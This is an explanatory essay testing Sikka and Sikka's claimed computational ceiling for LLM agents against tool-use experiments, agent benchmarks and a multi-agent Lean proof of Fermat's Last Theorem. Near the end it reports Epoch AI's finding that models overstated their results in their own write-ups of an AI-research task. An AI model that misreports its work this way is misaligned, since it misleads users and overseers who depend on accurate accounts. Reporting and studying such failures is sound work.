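An agent can write a program to produce the moves instead of making them itself. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the Apple study, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The program can be short because the same rule works for any number of disks, so only one number has to change to solve 20 disks instead of 15. To move n disks, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk,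 and then moves the n − 1 on top of it.

The paper's ceiling doesn't apply to the program's work, because an ordinary processor does it instead of the transformer. The amount of computation the transformer does depends on how much text it reads and writes. For a model the size of Llama-3.2-3B, writing a 200-token program takes about 1.3 trillion operations, whether the program runs for a millisecond or a week. If the model writes out the moves itself, it needs about 64 billion operations per move, while a processor needs perhaps a few dozen. The agent can also save a long result to a file so the model doesn't have to read it.

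A model with tools still has to write a correct program, and the program can't solve problems that are too hard for computers in general, such as deciding every question about Petri nets.

Shojaee and colleagues defend excluding tools by saying they wanted to know how well the models reason. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. They also doubt that a model can coordinate tools if it can't reliably carry out steps by itself. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher quoted by The Decoder, asks why one should judge the LLM alone when even ChatGPT gives it a code interpreter and internet access. Excluding tools makes sense for a study of what models can do unaided, but it makes the results weaker evidence for the Sikkas, whose theorem also covers agents.

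Several experiments compare how models perform on the same kind of task with and without tools. In the largest, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025. The main task was to put a row of up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the models got 17–42% right on their own and 76–94% with access to a program that finds exact solutions. The deterministic horizon is the number of swaps at which a model without tools succeeds half the time, and it lay between 19 and 31.

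These puzzles need very little computation. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, until none are left, always gives a shortest solution. Guo and colleagues also conclude that total capacity isn't the problem. By their estimate, one attention layer of a model like GPT-4o can distinguish about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ states, while 16 items have only about 2⁴⁴ possible orders. They think the model gets worse at picking out the current state as its own text gets longer. In the formula they fitted to GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. This gives a horizon of 22 steps for a 50% chance of success, but only about two steps for a 95% chance.

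Of the experimenters, Guo and colleagues come closest to supporting the Sikkas, because they argue that the limit lies in the transformer's design. Their evidence is that training on 5,000 ideal solutions improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but they tried this with just one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their comparison with tools also favors the tools, since the program always finds the right answer. The remaining errors came from the exchange between the model and the program, for example when the model copied something incorrectly.

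Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth (2026), in *Doing Less with More*, tested small models on 1,000 arithmetic expressions such as 78 × (186 − 172). Granite4-3B scored highest without tools, at 92.9%. With tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, it improved to 98.0%, and Qwen3.5-4B scored highest, at 99.9%. The expressions contain only 1.2 operations on average, and a model of this size performs billions for every token it writes, so the errors can't come from the models performing too few operations.

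Tools did not help every model. Llama-3.2-3B, which is the same family and size as the model the Sikkas measured, saw its score fall from 74.3% to 21.2% with tools. It called the tools but mostly answered in a sentence when the test required a bare number. Agents with tools were also slow at arithmetic. The best one took 6.8 seconds per expression, nearly a million times as long as a direct call to a Python function, which got every answer right. Garimella and colleagues conclude that software should use an ordinary function whenever the procedure is known.

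Two studies from November 2026 had models write programs to solve problems. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* compares written reasoning with programs in Python and in Lean on a set of arithmetic questions. The two languages did about equally well, and both did far better than written reasoning. But on another set of questions, written reasoning and Lean differed by only one correct answer for models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. *Seeing vs. Counting* covers 392 counting problems that the model has to read from diagrams. For three kinds of problem, 62% of the model's programs used a mathematical shortcut that gives the total without listing the cases. As with the Sikkas' own example of counting strings, the number of cases is then a poor measure of the work required.

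| Task | Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools or programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering items, more than 20 swaps | Twelve models | 17–42% | 76–94% |
| Short arithmetic expressions | Granite4-3B | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| Short arithmetic expressions | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.3% | 21.2% |
| Arithmetic questions of varying complexity | Results pooled | 38.4% | 95.0% with Python, 94.6% with Lean |
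| Counting problems in diagrams | The study's main model | 63% | 93% |

The results also partly address Apple's doubt about tools. Following a long series of steps and using a tool are different skills. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 17% of the longer reordering puzzles alone and 76% with the solver. The Llama model was fairly good at arithmetic but bad at using a calculator.

### What Sikka and Sikka say about agents

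In Theorem 1, Sikka and Sikka state that "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent" will unavoidably hallucinate on a task above the ceiling. But in their closing discussion, they describe their work as about "the limitations of individual LLMs" and say that several LLMs together can obviously do more. They cite Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, for the idea that intelligence can emerge from unintelligent parts. They also list composite systems, which combine an LLM with other components, among the ways to reduce the limits. Vishal Sikka made the same point to Wired when he spoke about components built around an LLM.

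The theorem and these remarks are compatible only if an "LLM-based agent" means a single LLM with nothing else that computes. Hardly any of the agents in the paper fit that description. An agent that books a hotel room has to use a booking system, and an agent that manages industrial equipment has to read sensors and send commands to a controller. Even the million-move system is more than a single LLM, because it makes many requests to one LLM and uses a simple program to count the votes. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to the theorem unless the theorem excludes that system, in which case it also excludes most of the agents that companies sell.

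The Sikkas' advice to take extreme care is better supported, because every model in the arithmetic comparison made mistakes when it worked alone. The experiments also support the kind of remedy they propose, since most of the models became much more reliable once a program did the exact work.

### Agents in late 2026

Puzzles and arithmetic are a poor guide to the work people want agents to do. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic later reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

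That is hard to reconcile with Futurism's headline that agents are mathematically incapable of functional work. It also shows the risk of inferring a permanent limit from failures, because someone who saw agents fail on 97.5% of the projects in 2025 could easily have concluded that agents would never be able to do the work. However, the index doesn't test Theorem 1, because nobody has worked out how many operations the projects require, and agents can use other software to do them. For the same reasons, agents' remaining failures are not evidence for the ceiling.

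In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under the direction of one researcher. The project, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), is a strong example of the Sikkas' own point that several LLMs together can do more than one alone. It was a much larger task than solving a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, and a single false step would have made the proof invalid. Like voting in the puzzle, Lean kept errors from building up, by rejecting faulty steps before other parts of the proof could depend on them.

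The agents had advantages that they would lack on many other tasks. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had a known proof to follow, and they could use Lean to check each part reliably. The project therefore shows that agents can do very long and exact work under these conditions, but not how they would do on a task without such a checker. It also can't refute a proven lower bound, because no one has shown that writing out a known proof requires more computation than the agents could do.

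Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested something closer to open-ended research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and they still did not fully solve the task.

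This failure doesn't support the ceiling either. The agents could run experiments on other computers, and people had already found a better method, so the task was solvable. The agents seem to have lacked a good enough idea. The Sikkas' concern about trust better fits Epoch AI's other finding, that the models' write-ups overstated their results. Those write-ups would have misled a user who relied on them, much as the Sikkas fear. But reporting a measured gain accurately takes hardly any computation, and a second agent could check the claim by comparing two numbers.
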